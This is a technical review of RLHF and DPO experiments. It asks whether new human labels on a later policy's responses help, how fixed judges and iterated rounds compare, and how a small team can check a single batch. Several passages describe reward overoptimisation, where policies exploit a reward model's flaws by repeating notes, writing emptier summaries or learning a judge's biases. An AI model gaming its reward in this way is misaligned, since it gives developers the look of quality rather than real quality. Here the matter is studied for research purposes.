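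They therefore ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness, training two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings. They trained one policy's reward model on about 44,000 comparisons, all between responses from the initial model. They trained the other policy's reward model on the same total number, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the initial model, the best-of-*N* stage and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers compared versions of both policies from various points in training and clearly preferred those whose reward model used the mixed data.

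This is probably the best evidence from human labels that later responses are worth labelling. The starting model could already hold a useful conversation, so the result doesn't depend on a first batch of incompetent responses, as the summarisation result may. The very light KL penalty also let the policies move a long way, and new rounds should help most in that case, according to Gao and colleagues' estimate.

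But the budgets were equal only in the labels used to train the final reward models. The team had chosen the best-of-*N* responses with a reward model trained on all the first-stage data. It then trained the weekly policies with reward models that had probably been trained on most of the 96,000 helpfulness comparisons collected by that time. A developer with only 44,000 labels would have had weaker policies to sample from, and the later labels might have been less useful.

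The mixture also combines two kinds of later label. If the best-of-*N* responses provided most of the benefit, a developer could get it by labelling a second batch of best-of-16 responses and training the policy only once. Anthropic did no run with an equal amount of data from just the first two stages, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two kinds. The mixture also drew on several models, while the other dataset used only one, and that variety may have helped regardless of when the labels were collected.

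The team thought the crowdworkers' work had probably improved during the project too, and said this made the weekly rounds harder to judge. Experienced crowdworkers may also have steered conversations towards more unusual topics, because the team discouraged repetition. Each policy trained on prompts from its own set of comparisons and on model-written prompts, so any change in topics would have affected the reinforcement learning as well as the labels.

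### Separating the source from the number

With simulated labels, researchers can repeat runs and vary one thing at a time. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* extends the single-batch experiments of Gao and colleagues to four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. In each round, the current policy gave two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. The policies had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on these labels had 70 or 160 million. The researchers trained each policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a penalty weight of only 0.0001.

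They tried three ways of using the accumulated labels, restarting the policy from the supervised model each time. The table compares the final reward model from each version with the first-round reward model.

| Reward model | Labels it learned from | Whose responses people would have read | Labels bought by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,000 | The supervised model's | 1,000 |
| Fourth round, latest batch only | 1,000 | The third trained policy's | 4,000 |
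| Fourth round, sample of all batches | 1,000 | The supervised model's and three trained policies' | 4,000 |
| Fourth round, all batches together | 4,000 | The supervised model's and three trained policies' | 4,000 |

First-round policies collapsed after moving more than about 200 nats from the supervised model, and their average gold score fell below zero. At the same distance, fourth-round policies still had positive scores, even when their reward models had learned from only 1,000 labels, the same number as in the first round. The number of labels therefore can't explain the difference, and new prompts probably can't either, since the method reuses the same instructions in each round. This is the clearest evidence that the source of a label matters in itself, although the researchers repeated the version with only the latest batch four times, compared with eight for the others.

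Using all 4,000 labels gave the best gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The smaller sample covered the same policies in equal proportions, so its lower scores must come mainly from having fewer labels. The smaller sample did slightly better than the latest batch alone, which suggests that labels on earlier policies' responses were still useful.

No version of the experiment used all 4,000 labels on the supervised model's responses, so it leaves out the comparison most needed by a developer with a fixed number of labels. Such a batch might have done nearly as well as the 4,000 labels spread over four rounds. Extra labels tend to help most when there are very few, and 1,000 were too few for Gao and colleagues' reward models to do much better than chance. The missing run should take only about nine hours per repetition on one GPU, since all four rounds took about 35 hours.

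The distances are also much larger than most developers would allow. Even with Anthropic's very light penalty, the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats. A developer who stops well before 200 nats would avoid the first-round collapse without buying more labels. But pooling all the batches has an advantage between 50 and 200 nats, which would still be relevant for a project like Anthropic's.

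Most of the improvement came early, and the gains levelled off after three rounds. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Average scores did not show all of the problem. When the researchers compared the full distributions of reward-model and gold scores, the two diverged again at large distances in every round, most quickly in the first.

Repeated rounds helped much less when the researchers continued training the previous policy instead of restarting from the supervised model. In the version that drew a 1,000-label sample from all the batches, the continued policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. With restarts, the same sampling method produced better policies every round. A collapsed policy gives bad responses that are often alike, so labels on them are a poor guide to good ones.

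As a compromise, the researchers also tried starting each round from a weighted average of the previous policy's parameters before and after training. This improved results steadily, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely did not recover. Someone who tested repeated rounds only by continuing from the last policy could conclude that later labels don't help, when the starting point caused the poor results.

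Keeping the old reward models partly substituted for keeping the old labels. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores from all rounds did no better than using the newest model. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest by the fourth round came close to the results of pooling all the labels.

### Dividing a budget between rounds

If later labels were worth much more than early ones, a developer should save most of the budget for the last round. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested this with DPO. They first fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and trained it on existing preference pairs, using 10,000 examples in all. They then ran three rounds in which the current policy produced new responses and a reward model, PairRM, labelled them. The table shows how often PairRM and GPT-4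 preferred the final policy's responses to GPT-4's.

| Instructions in each round | Win rate according to PairRM | Win rate according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| 10,000 each time | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

Yang and colleagues recommend collecting more labels in the early rounds, because they reason that a better early policy produces better responses to label later. But the differences between schedules are too small to be strong evidence for this. The benchmark, AlpacaEval, has only 805 instructions, so each win rate has a standard error of more than one percentage point. PairRM also favoured the even split over the schedule with more labels at the start.

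The results make it unlikely that late labels are worth several times as much as early ones, because both judges ranked the schedule with the most late labels last. But every schedule had three rounds, so the results only compare ways of dividing labels among rounds, and a developer could still lose a lot by dropping the later rounds.

Yang and colleagues also trained a policy on all 30,000 instructions in a single round, and it did worse than their best three-round method. The three-round method used only 15,000 labelled pairs, 5,000 per round, so the single round seems to have had at least as many labels. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the missing run with all labels on the starting model's responses, and it favours repeated rounds.

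The two policies also differed in how the researchers chose pairs to label. In the three-round method, the policy gave eight responses to each instruction. The researchers scored these with the log-ratios that DPO treats as rewards and picked the two with the closest scores. They then kept only the half of the instructions where those two scores were closest. They chose pairs this way to collect labels where the policy was least sure which response was better.

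The single-round policy seems to have skipped the second step, and Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to that step. In an earlier one-round test, adding the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps to 15,000 others made the policy worse. The extra labels in the single batch may therefore have hurt its policy.

When the researchers chose pairs at random, the policy improved for the first one or two of three rounds and then got worse. In this experiment, the choice of pairs mattered at least as much as when the labels arrived. Fresh responses alone may also account for part of any gain from new rounds of DPO.

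The same method might work less well with human labellers. The pairs with the closest scores are often hard for people to judge, whereas the experiment treats PairRM's verdicts as correct. On pairs chosen for their small score gaps, the policy's own ranking agreed with PairRM's about 55% of the time, compared with 61% to 63% on pairs chosen for large gaps. Yang and colleagues assumed that every label costs the same, but acknowledge that people find some pairs harder than others.

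### Rounds that didn't help

A later label is useful only if it is reliable enough to correct the policy. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied labels that are not reliable enough in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. For school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely, they had a small language model write example responses for a larger model and then judge the larger model's attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran several rounds of DPO, each with new labels on the latest policy's responses.

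The rounds brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. Each round added labels and collected them on newer responses, two advantages that an equal-budget comparison tries to separate. If the two together don't help, replacing early labels with later ones is unlikely to help either. In the mathematics task, DPO did improve the model when the researchers used correct answers to choose the better response, so unreliable labels were a large part of the problem.

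Unreliable labels make it hard to choose how far to let the policy move from the supervised model. With correct labels, Ye and colleagues got the best results from a weak penalty on this movement, because the supervised model had learned many errors from its examples and needed to change a lot. With unreliable labels, a weak penalty led to overoptimisation, and only a narrow range of stronger penalties produced any gain. A strong penalty also kept the policy close to the errors it was supposed to unlearn.

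Ye and colleagues found a better use for the comparisons, which they call iterative label refinement. They split the example responses into two halves and train a separate model on each. Each model then answers the prompts from the half it didn't see, so that it can't repeat memorised responses. A labeller compares each new answer with the existing example, and the new answers the labeller prefers replace up to 15% of the examples in each round. They then fine-tune a new model from scratch on the improved set.

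This method outperformed both supervised fine-tuning and repeated DPO in all four simulated settings. The labeller's comparisons were necessary, because performance fell when the researchers replaced examples without asking a labeller.

The researchers checked the result on a 70-billion-parameter model, with people working under time pressure. Participants took one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 example responses, and 30 to 60 seconds to judge each pair. Label refinement and DPO both received 1,000 comparisons per round for two rounds. Label refinement improved the model faster and more consistently than DPO, which made slow progress with a strong penalty and levelled off with a weak one. Both methods used the same number of labels, so the difference came from what people compared and how each method used their answers.

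The study doesn't support labelling everything in one batch, since refinement also works in rounds. Ye and colleagues didn't test either method with all 2,000 comparisons on the first model's responses. They tested only DPO, and caution that a pipeline with a separate reward model and PPO might behave differently. The DPO results are also a little uneven, because they collected the second round of comparisons for one penalty weight and reused them for the others, so most of the DPO policies learned from labels on another policy's responses.

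Repeated rounds can also fail when there are too few labels, as may have happened to the writer Gwern. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, he describes adapting Ziegler and colleagues' code to train a small GPT-2 model to write folk tunes in text notation. Between November 2019 and January 2020 he ran 23 rounds, several times as many as the company projects did. He collected about 7,400 ratings, or roughly 320 per round.

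When he compared tunes without knowing which model had written them, the preference-trained model won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%, although he reports 46%. Allowing for chance, the true win rate is probably between 38% and 51%, so the training is unlikely to have produced a large improvement.

Gwern suspected that he had too few ratings, since Ziegler and colleagues used up to 60,000 on their harder tasks. The reward model was also easy to exploit, giving high scores to tunes that repeated the same few notes. He built up a long list of such patterns, and his rating script automatically marked tunes containing them as bad. He noted that the small reward model apparently couldn't learn that exact repetition was bad in general. Labels on the policy's latest mistakes trained the reward model to reject particular patterns, but the policy could then learn to produce others.

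A larger reward model might have learned the general rule from the same ratings. The number of ratings may also have been the main obstacle, and the rounds may have made no difference. Gwern didn't train a policy on 7,400 ratings of the original model's tunes, and such a policy might have failed just as badly.

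## Whether new responses scored by a fixed judge can replace new labels

In Yang and colleagues' three rounds of DPO, an existing reward model supplied every label. Much of the evidence cited for iteration comes from setups like this, where the policy generates new responses in each round and a fixed judge labels them. A fixed judge is a reward model or language model that isn't updated during the project.

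The outer loop is meant to collect new human labels. If a judge fitted to the first batch can label later responses well enough, a developer still benefits from sampling again but has no reason to keep paying labellers. PPO on a single batch of labels already works this way, and rounds of DPO with a fixed judge do much the same in a few large steps. If those rounds beat ordinary DPO, new responses must be useful, but new human labels might still add nothing.

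### Three rounds with one judge

Groups without much money can rarely afford human labels in every round, so *RLHF Workflow* sets out a recipe that doesn't need them. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on public example responses, then used 60,000 prompts, 20,000 in each of three rounds. A round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, half of them with more randomness than the other half. In the first round, the current policy is the supervised model. The paper gives the number of responses as 8 in one place and 16 in another.
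2. A fixed reward model scores all the responses.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt form a preference pair. The researchers drop the pair if the two are identical.
4. DPO trains the policy on all the pairs collected so far. Training continues from the previous round's policy, but still measures log-ratios against the supervised model.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* also describes a theoretical version of this algorithm, in which the verdicts in each round come from the preferences the policy is meant to learn. Its guarantee for repeated rounds covers only that version. In the practical version, the verdicts come from a reward model, so even perfect optimisation would teach the policy that model's preferences, including its mistakes.

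The three rounds did better than offline DPO on all three chat benchmarks.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 10.2% | 7.69 | 5.6% |
| Offline DPO | 22.5% | 8.17 | 22.4% |
| Three rounds of DPO | 31.3% | 8.46 | 29.1% |

On six tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and truthfulness, the two DPO models were within 1.5 points of each other.

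The researchers trained the offline model for one pass on Nectar, a separate public preference dataset, so its prompts, responses and labels all differed from those in the three rounds. Any of these differences could account for some of the nine-point gain on AlpacaEval.

The judge had also learned from far more labels than a single batch usually contains. The researchers fitted it to about 849,000 pairs from ten public datasets. People had labelled 32% of these pairs, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 had labelled the rest. Five of the policy's six sources of prompts were also among the judge's datasets, so the judge had already learned from many models' answers to similar questions. It started from the chat version of Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on preferences. A judge fitted to 10,000 labels on one supervised model's responses would have much less information to learn from.

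Sampling from the latest policy lost most of its benefit with a worse judge. With UltraRM-13B as the judge, a public reward model with a stronger bias towards long responses, the policy's win rate was lower than the offline model's on AlpacaEval, at 20.7%, and slightly higher on Arena-Hard, at 24.3%.

### Sampling only once

A developer may be able to get some of this benefit without repeating the sampling. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, sampled only from the supervised model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They drew 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. A fixed reward model scored the responses, and the researchers kept every pair with a clear enough predicted preference, for example at least an 85% probability that people would choose the higher-scoring response. They then ran DPO once on those pairs.

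In one test, Khaki and his co-authors trained the judge only on human labels from WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser. They also ran ordinary DPO on pairs from the same dataset, so both methods used the same human judgements. GPT-4 scored the results.

| Training | Pairs | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | None | 60.2% | 5.12 |
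| DPO on the original labelled pairs | 12,193 | 65.6% | 5.14 |
| DPO on the best and worst of 16 responses | 12,193 | 69.2% | 5.24 |
| DPO on every pair above an 80% threshold | 29,698 | 72.9% | 5.31 |
| PPO with the same judge | Fresh responses throughout | 65.2% | 4.95 |

With equal numbers of pairs, the sampled responses gave a win rate 3.6 points higher on AlpacaEval than the original ones. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The same comparison on Anthropic's helpfulness data gave a gap of 7.2 points, but the judge there had also been trained on several other datasets.

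PPO sampled from the current policy throughout and did no better than DPO trained on the original pairs. This shows that newer responses don't guarantee a better policy, but it is weak evidence about PPO in general, because Khaki and colleagues had to compress the models to fit PPO into memory and trained for only 150 to 200 steps.

The researchers think their method works partly because the supervised model generated both responses in every pair. The WebGPT responses came from elsewhere, so ordinary DPO was training Llama 2 on text it might never have generated. If this is the reason, a developer whose labelled pairs already come from the supervised model should gain little by sampling from that model again.

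In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label pairs of summaries from a supervised model, then fitted a reward model to those labels. DPO on new summaries from the supervised model, scored by the reward model, did about as well as DPO on the original pairs. But when they sampled summaries from the DPO-trained policy and trained it again with the same reward model, the policy improved further. In this case, sampling from a later policy helped even though the reward model had learned only from the supervised model's summaries.

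### Why fresh responses help when the labels stay the same

This result is puzzling because neither fitting a reward model nor having the policy write more text adds information about what people prefer. The reward model's information about preferences comes only from the labels and the underlying language model. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and reinforcement learning lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same preferences and training finds the optimum in both cases. Under these conditions, using a separate judge has no benefit.

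Scoring new responses with a fixed judge usually helps in practice. Tang and colleagues compared offline and online training on four public datasets: one of summaries, two of Anthropic's conversations, and one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. An 11-billion-parameter model provided the preference labels in place of people. The researchers trained the offline policy directly on these labels. For the online policy, they trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same labels and used it to judge the policy's new responses. Both policies had the same loss function.

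At the same KL divergence from the supervised model, the online policy generally had a higher win rate than the offline policy, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. It did better even though the researchers tried many training settings for the offline policy and only one for the online policy. Both policies eventually got worse with further training. The researchers then tested five explanations for the gap between the two policies.

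| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more kinds of response | Save every pair from an online run and train an offline policy on them in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The responses in the fixed dataset are too poor | Train an offline policy on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the supervised model |
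| The offline policy is less accurate than the preference model at ranking pairs | Compare each policy's accuracy at ranking pairs with the quality of its own responses | The preference model was more accurate, but policies that ranked pairs better did not write better responses |
| The loss function compares two responses | Use a loss that doesn't | The gap remained |
| The policy is too small | Use larger policies | The gap remained |

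In the first test, an offline policy trained on the saved pairs in their original order repeated the online run almost exactly. A little shuffling did no harm, but a lot made the result much worse. The pairs seem to be most useful while the policy is still likely to write responses like them.

In the second test, the stand-in for human judgement labelled the pairs afresh, so the labels on a good policy's responses were correct, but they were still nearly useless for training the supervised model with an offline method. A team that uses DPO and restarts from the supervised model may therefore gain little from labels on a much later policy's responses. This needn't be a problem for a team that trains a reward model first, because the policy then trains on its own responses and only the reward model has to learn from the later ones. Restarting worked well in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in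 Iterated RLHF* for this reason.

DPO and similar methods can also make both responses in a pair less likely, because they depend only on the responses' relative probabilities. In these experiments, the preferred responses in the dataset became less likely over time, especially with offline training. The lost probability must go to other responses, which may be good or bad. An online method samples some of those responses, so the judge can mark down the bad ones.

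Tang and colleagues concluded that sampling from the current policy is fundamentally important. Swamy's team objected that this doesn't explain how the new samples help, since a model fitted to the old data labels them. They ran their own tests with Pythia models on summarising Reddit posts. For the online version, they took 25 samples per prompt and paired the ones that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Everything else was the same as in the offline version, including the optimiser, the starting model and the number of training steps.

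Online DPO won again, and the researchers found problems with several common explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra responses simply make the best policy easier to find. The reward model kept its advantage in the GPT-4o experiment, where all the labelled responses came from the supervised model. It should have lost that advantage if it depended on learning from more varied data. Swamy's team also found that reward models were more accurate even on responses like those in the training data, so better generalisation to unfamiliar responses, which other researchers had suggested, can't be the whole explanation.

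They propose instead that judging is easier to learn than writing. Learning what makes a summary bad, such as a missing main point, is easier than learning to write a good summary of any post. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from a limited number of labels. Reinforcement learning and DPO start with the same information from the labels, but reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that do well under some simple rule, while DPO has to search all possible policies.

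There is some evidence that the rule for judging summaries is simple. Reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as reward models of the policy's size, and larger ones brought no clear improvement. The researchers claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. It may also fit some tasks less well, since checking a long technical answer can be as hard as writing it.

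### Getting the judge's benefit without new responses

If part of the advantage comes from having a separate judge, a developer might be able to gain that part without sampling. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tried this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They first confirmed that a separate preference model learned more from the same labels than a DPO policy did. It estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst responses from sets of 2 to 16.

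Their method, DP3O, trains the policy on the original pairs but softens the labels. Ordinary DPO treats every label as certain. DP3O replaces it with a target probability:

$$q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

Here $\hat p$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that people would choose the labelled winner, and α sets the weight of the original label. If the judge's estimate is 60% and α is 0.5, the target is 80%, and training stops widening the gap between the two scores at about 1.4 points. With an ordinary label the target is 100%, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even when the pair was nearly a tie.

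The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's data with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. A larger reward model replaced human raters and also scored the results. The comparison with three rounds of DPO was fair in one important respect, because the judge and the offline policies were all trained on the same labels.

| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
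| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Three rounds of DPO with a fixed judge | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O closed about half the gap between offline DPO and the three rounds of iterative DPO without new responses or labels, a gain that people might otherwise credit to iteration. The paper's abstract calls its performance "comparable" to that of iterative DPO, which is generous given that it still trailed by 4.7 points. Results were worse when Zhang and colleagues took the soft labels from a DPO policy instead of a separate preference model, so the kind of judge matters as well as the softening of the labels.

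This is consistent with Tang's finding that better ranking doesn't lead to better writing. Tang's team measured how well each policy could rank pairs, while Zhang's changed the quality of the labels that the policy learned from. Accurate labels can improve a policy's writing without making the policy good at ranking pairs.

None of these experiments compared a fixed judge with new labels on the later policy's responses. They show that a developer can get more out of the first batch of labels by fitting a judge to it and using that judge to score new responses. A second batch of labels might improve the policy further, particularly once the judge starts to make mistakes.

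### When a fixed judge fails

Repeating the sampling can't correct the judge. In *RLHF Workflow* the penalty always refers back to the supervised model, so every round aims at the same best policy and later rounds can only get closer to it. Swamy and colleagues instead penalised movement away from whichever policy wrote the latest responses. If each of *k* such rounds reached its optimum, the factor e^(*r*/β) from the judge's score *r* would apply *k* times:

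$$\pi_k(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

A single round with a penalty of β/*k* would produce the same policy, so three rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at about 0.033. With a fixed judge, adding rounds of this kind has the same effect as weakening the penalty, including the same risk of overoptimisation. New human labels are different because they change *r*.

The risk is greatest when the judge has seen only the supervised model's responses. In Tang's experiments, the preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the preference model's training data, which partly explains why the policy eventually got worse. Nie and colleagues' reward models likewise did much worse on each new month's conversations until the team added labels from that month. Swamy's GPT-4o experiment shows that such a judge can still be useful for one more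 round of sampling, but not how many rounds would be too many.

A judge can also be poor from the start. Zhang and his co-authors reversed some of the labels at random before fitting the judge and training the policies. The table gives average win rates.

| Labels reversed | Offline DPO | DP3O | Fixed judge, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 41.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% |
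| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 40.9% | 44.2% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.3% |

Each round improved the policy when the labels were accurate but made it worse when 45% of them were reversed. With the reversed labels, the final policy lost to the supervised model about five times out of six, while offline DPO was harmed much less. Each round trains on the responses that the judge ranks highest and lowest, which exaggerates the judge's mistakes, and the next round repeats this with the resulting policy.

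Ordinary human labels are better than this. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on 73% of pairs, which means that each of them departed from a common standard on about 16% of pairs if their mistakes were independent. But the experiment used fewer than 5,000 training prompts, and a small team could realistically start with a small batch of quite noisy labels.

Failures can be hard to see when the judge that guides training, or a model that shares its preferences, also scores the final result, because a policy that learns to exploit the judge's mistakes will then score higher. In *RLHF Workflow*, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 had labelled about two thirds of the judge's training pairs, and GPT-4 scored both AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The improvement on those benchmarks may therefore partly reflect how well the policy had learned GPT-4's preferences.

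For example, the researchers noticed that their policy's responses had become much longer than the supervised model's, so they subtracted a small length penalty from the judge's score. This shortened the responses by about 40%. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.3% to 38.1%, but the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 29.1% to 22.1%. Without people to read the responses, it's unclear which benchmark better reflected their quality. The researchers also found settings that raised the AlpacaEval score to 44.8% but made performance on academic tests much worse. They chose which version to publish by having people evaluate responses to randomly chosen prompts.

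Swamy's team used GPT-4o to calculate the win rates in their main experiment. To check for this problem, they also measured, without GPT-4o, how well each policy fitted the original human labels while staying close to the supervised model. The online version still did better, which makes it less likely that the policy was merely exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, although this check isn't the same as asking people to read the new summaries.

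### Language models and automatic checks as judges

A general language model used as a judge can add information that the first labels lacked, because its verdicts draw on everything it learned in its own training. Unlike a reward model fitted to the batch, it wasn't trained specifically on the supervised model's responses, so it won't necessarily become less accurate as the policy moves away from them. The main worry is that its verdicts may match people's preferences on ordinary responses but not on the strange ones that a heavily trained policy produces.

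Based on Geng and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o's scores for the Tülu 3 data cost less than four cents per prompt. At that price, a developer can have every new policy's responses judged, so the argument for stopping after one batch depends on the cost of training and sampling. The scores are new labels in the sense that nobody had judged those responses before. But if the judge model misjudges a certain kind of response, it will do so in every round.

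In Swamy's 2025 experiment, GPT-4o's labels helped improve the policy even after DPO. But GPT-4o also scored the final summaries, so the experiment shows that the method can teach a policy GPT-4o's preferences, but not whether people would have liked the summaries better.

The language model also has to be a good enough judge. The small one that Ye and colleagues (2025) used was too unreliable for DPO to make much progress, even though it judged the latest policy's responses in every round.

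For some tasks, a program can check answers by comparing them with a known solution or running code against a set of tests. Unlike a reward model, this check stays just as accurate when the policy writes unfamiliar responses, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on how the policy reached it. The policy can therefore keep sampling new responses for as long as it improves, without another round of human labels. Swamy and colleagues point out that developers trained reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 with reinforcement learning on the models' own responses. In Ye and colleagues' mathematics task, DPO improved the model only after correct answers replaced the small language model's judgements.

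An automatic check, however, covers only what it measures. A check on the final answer gives full marks to lucky guesses and to solutions that no student could follow. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. A developer who wants clear explanations as well as correct answers still needs a judge for the explanations, and that judge can become unreliable as the policy changes, as on any other writing task.

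## When a single batch is good enough, and how to check

When a task has no reliable automatic check, a team that can afford only one batch of human labels has to judge beforehand whether it will be enough and test afterwards whether it was. Several conditions make success more likely, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others, and meeting them all does not guarantee success.

### Conditions that favour one batch

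The supervised model should already give good responses fairly often, because labellers can teach the reward model what a good response looks like only if some of the responses they compare are good. If 20% of responses are good and labellers see four per prompt, about 59% of prompts will have a mix of good and bad ones. If only 2% are good, about 8% of prompts will have a mix, and most labels will rank one bad response above another. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier comparisons and notes that online methods do especially well against offline ones when high-reward responses are rare under the starting model. That evidence is about new responses rather than new labels, but later labels also seemed to help in Ziegler's summarisation task, where few of the starting model's summaries were accurate. A team can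 check how often the model gives good responses by reading 100 of them before it pays for any labels. If none is good, the true rate is probably below 3%.

A narrow task helps because labels on one prompt are more useful for the others. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the useful divergence for *M* comparisons falls to log(1 + 2*pM*) when only a share *p* of all responses could answer a given prompt. With 10,000 comparisons, it drops from 9.9 nats to 7.6 if *p* is a tenth, and to 5.3 if *p* is a hundredth. Nobody can measure *p* for a real task, but a batch of the same size should support less training when the prompts have little in common.

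Quality also has to be easy to recognise, as it was in Ziegler's style tasks, where early labels worked about as well as later ones. But training can still go wrong on a narrow task with a clear standard. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether a news article supported a summary of it. The models were right on 87% to 91% of held-out examples, depending on their size. But they scored accuracy and not usefulness, so policies trained against them learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary that claims very little is unlikely to contradict its source.

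Mild optimisation keeps the policy near the responses that people labelled. When Eisenstein and his co-authors selected the best of up to 64 responses, the policy moved at most about 3.2 nats. Reinforcement learning moved it much further, and in many runs a larger reward model's scores fell while the training score was still rising. For a small team, best-of-*N* selection without policy training may be the safest way to use a single batch, though generating each answer then takes *N* times as much computation.

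The batch and the reward model have to be large enough. Gao and colleagues found a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, although they mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted it. A bigger reward model may not make up for a batch below that threshold. With very few labels, DPO may be the better choice. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) found that DPO beat reinforcement learning on the smallest datasets it tested and lost to it on larger ones.

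The next condition is that the sampled responses should be varied. There is little direct evidence for this, but the reward model can't learn from labels whether people like a feature if every response has it or none does. *RLHF Workflow* and *Llama 2* both mixed more and less random samples, without testing how much this helped. More randomness also produces more bad text, and labels on obviously bad text do little to help a reward model tell a good answer from a slightly better one.

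Finally, the labels have to be reliable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reversed 25% of their simulated labels to imitate human disagreement. This was a harsh test, because two labellers who each make independent mistakes on 25% of pairs agree on only 62.5%, well below the 73% that Stiennon and colleagues measured. A team can estimate its own error rate by having two people label each of a few hundred pairs. If agreement is near 60%, better instructions or more time per label will probably help more than a second round, because the new labels would be just as unreliable.

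### A procedure for a small team

Suppose a team can pay for about 10,000 labels. A reasonable plan is:

1. Sample four responses to each prompt, two at a low temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and two at a higher one. Alternatively, sample from several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during supervised fine-tuning. Record which model and setting produced each response.
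2. Have people label a few hundred pairs, read the ones they disagree on, and correct the instructions. Then label the rest.
3. Set aside 10% of the prompts, with all their labels, as a validation set. Fit the reward model to the others.
4. Train a policy from the supervised model at each of three or four penalty weights, saving checkpoints along the way.
5. On new prompts, have people compare responses from the checkpoints with responses from the supervised model, without knowing which is which.
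6. Keep the checkpoint that people prefer most often, even if later ones have higher reward-model scores.

The trial in step 2 matters more with one batch than with several. Lambert reports that teams expect to throw out a larger share of the early deliveries in a labelling contract because of quality problems. A team that labels everything at once has no later deliveries to use instead.

In step 3, the team should split the data by prompt, because pairs drawn from the same four responses overlap. If some pairs from a prompt go into training and others into validation, the reward model will look more accurate than it is.

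The right penalty weight varies between projects because its effect depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. With noisy labels and a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and the policy improved much less as a result. If the penalty mainly ends the improvement sooner, as Gao and colleagues found, checkpoints from one lightly penalised run would serve almost as well as several runs with different weights, with much less computation.

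### What the human check costs

The check measures a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer the trained policy. For a win rate *p* measured on *n* independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest when *p* is one half, which gives these figures.

| Comparisons | Margin of error | Share of a 10,000-label budget |
|---|---|---|
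| 100 | 10 points | 1% |
| 400 | 5 points | 4% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 10% |

With 400 comparisons, a measured win rate of 60% is good evidence that the policy has improved, while 53% is not. Each comparison should use a different prompt, because ten verdicts on one prompt are much weaker evidence than one verdict on each of ten prompts.

The number of labels needed rises quickly with the number of checkpoints. Four runs with three checkpoints each would need 4,800 labels at 400 per checkpoint, nearly half as many as the original batch. Picking the winner from that many noisy results also makes it look better than it is. If all 12 checkpoints had a true win rate of 60%, the best of them would score about 64% on average. A plan that takes only 2,000 labels is to give each checkpoint 100 comparisons, compare the two best directly with 400, and then test the winner against the supervised model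 with 400 more on new prompts.

Comparing the two best checkpoints directly is more efficient than comparing each with the supervised model. Suppose the two checkpoints would beat the supervised model 62% and 66% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better checkpoint would beat the other about 54% of the time. With 400 direct comparisons, that win rate is 1.7 standard errors above an even split. With 400 comparisons of each checkpoint against the supervised model, or 800 in total, the four-point gap is only 1.2 standard errors.

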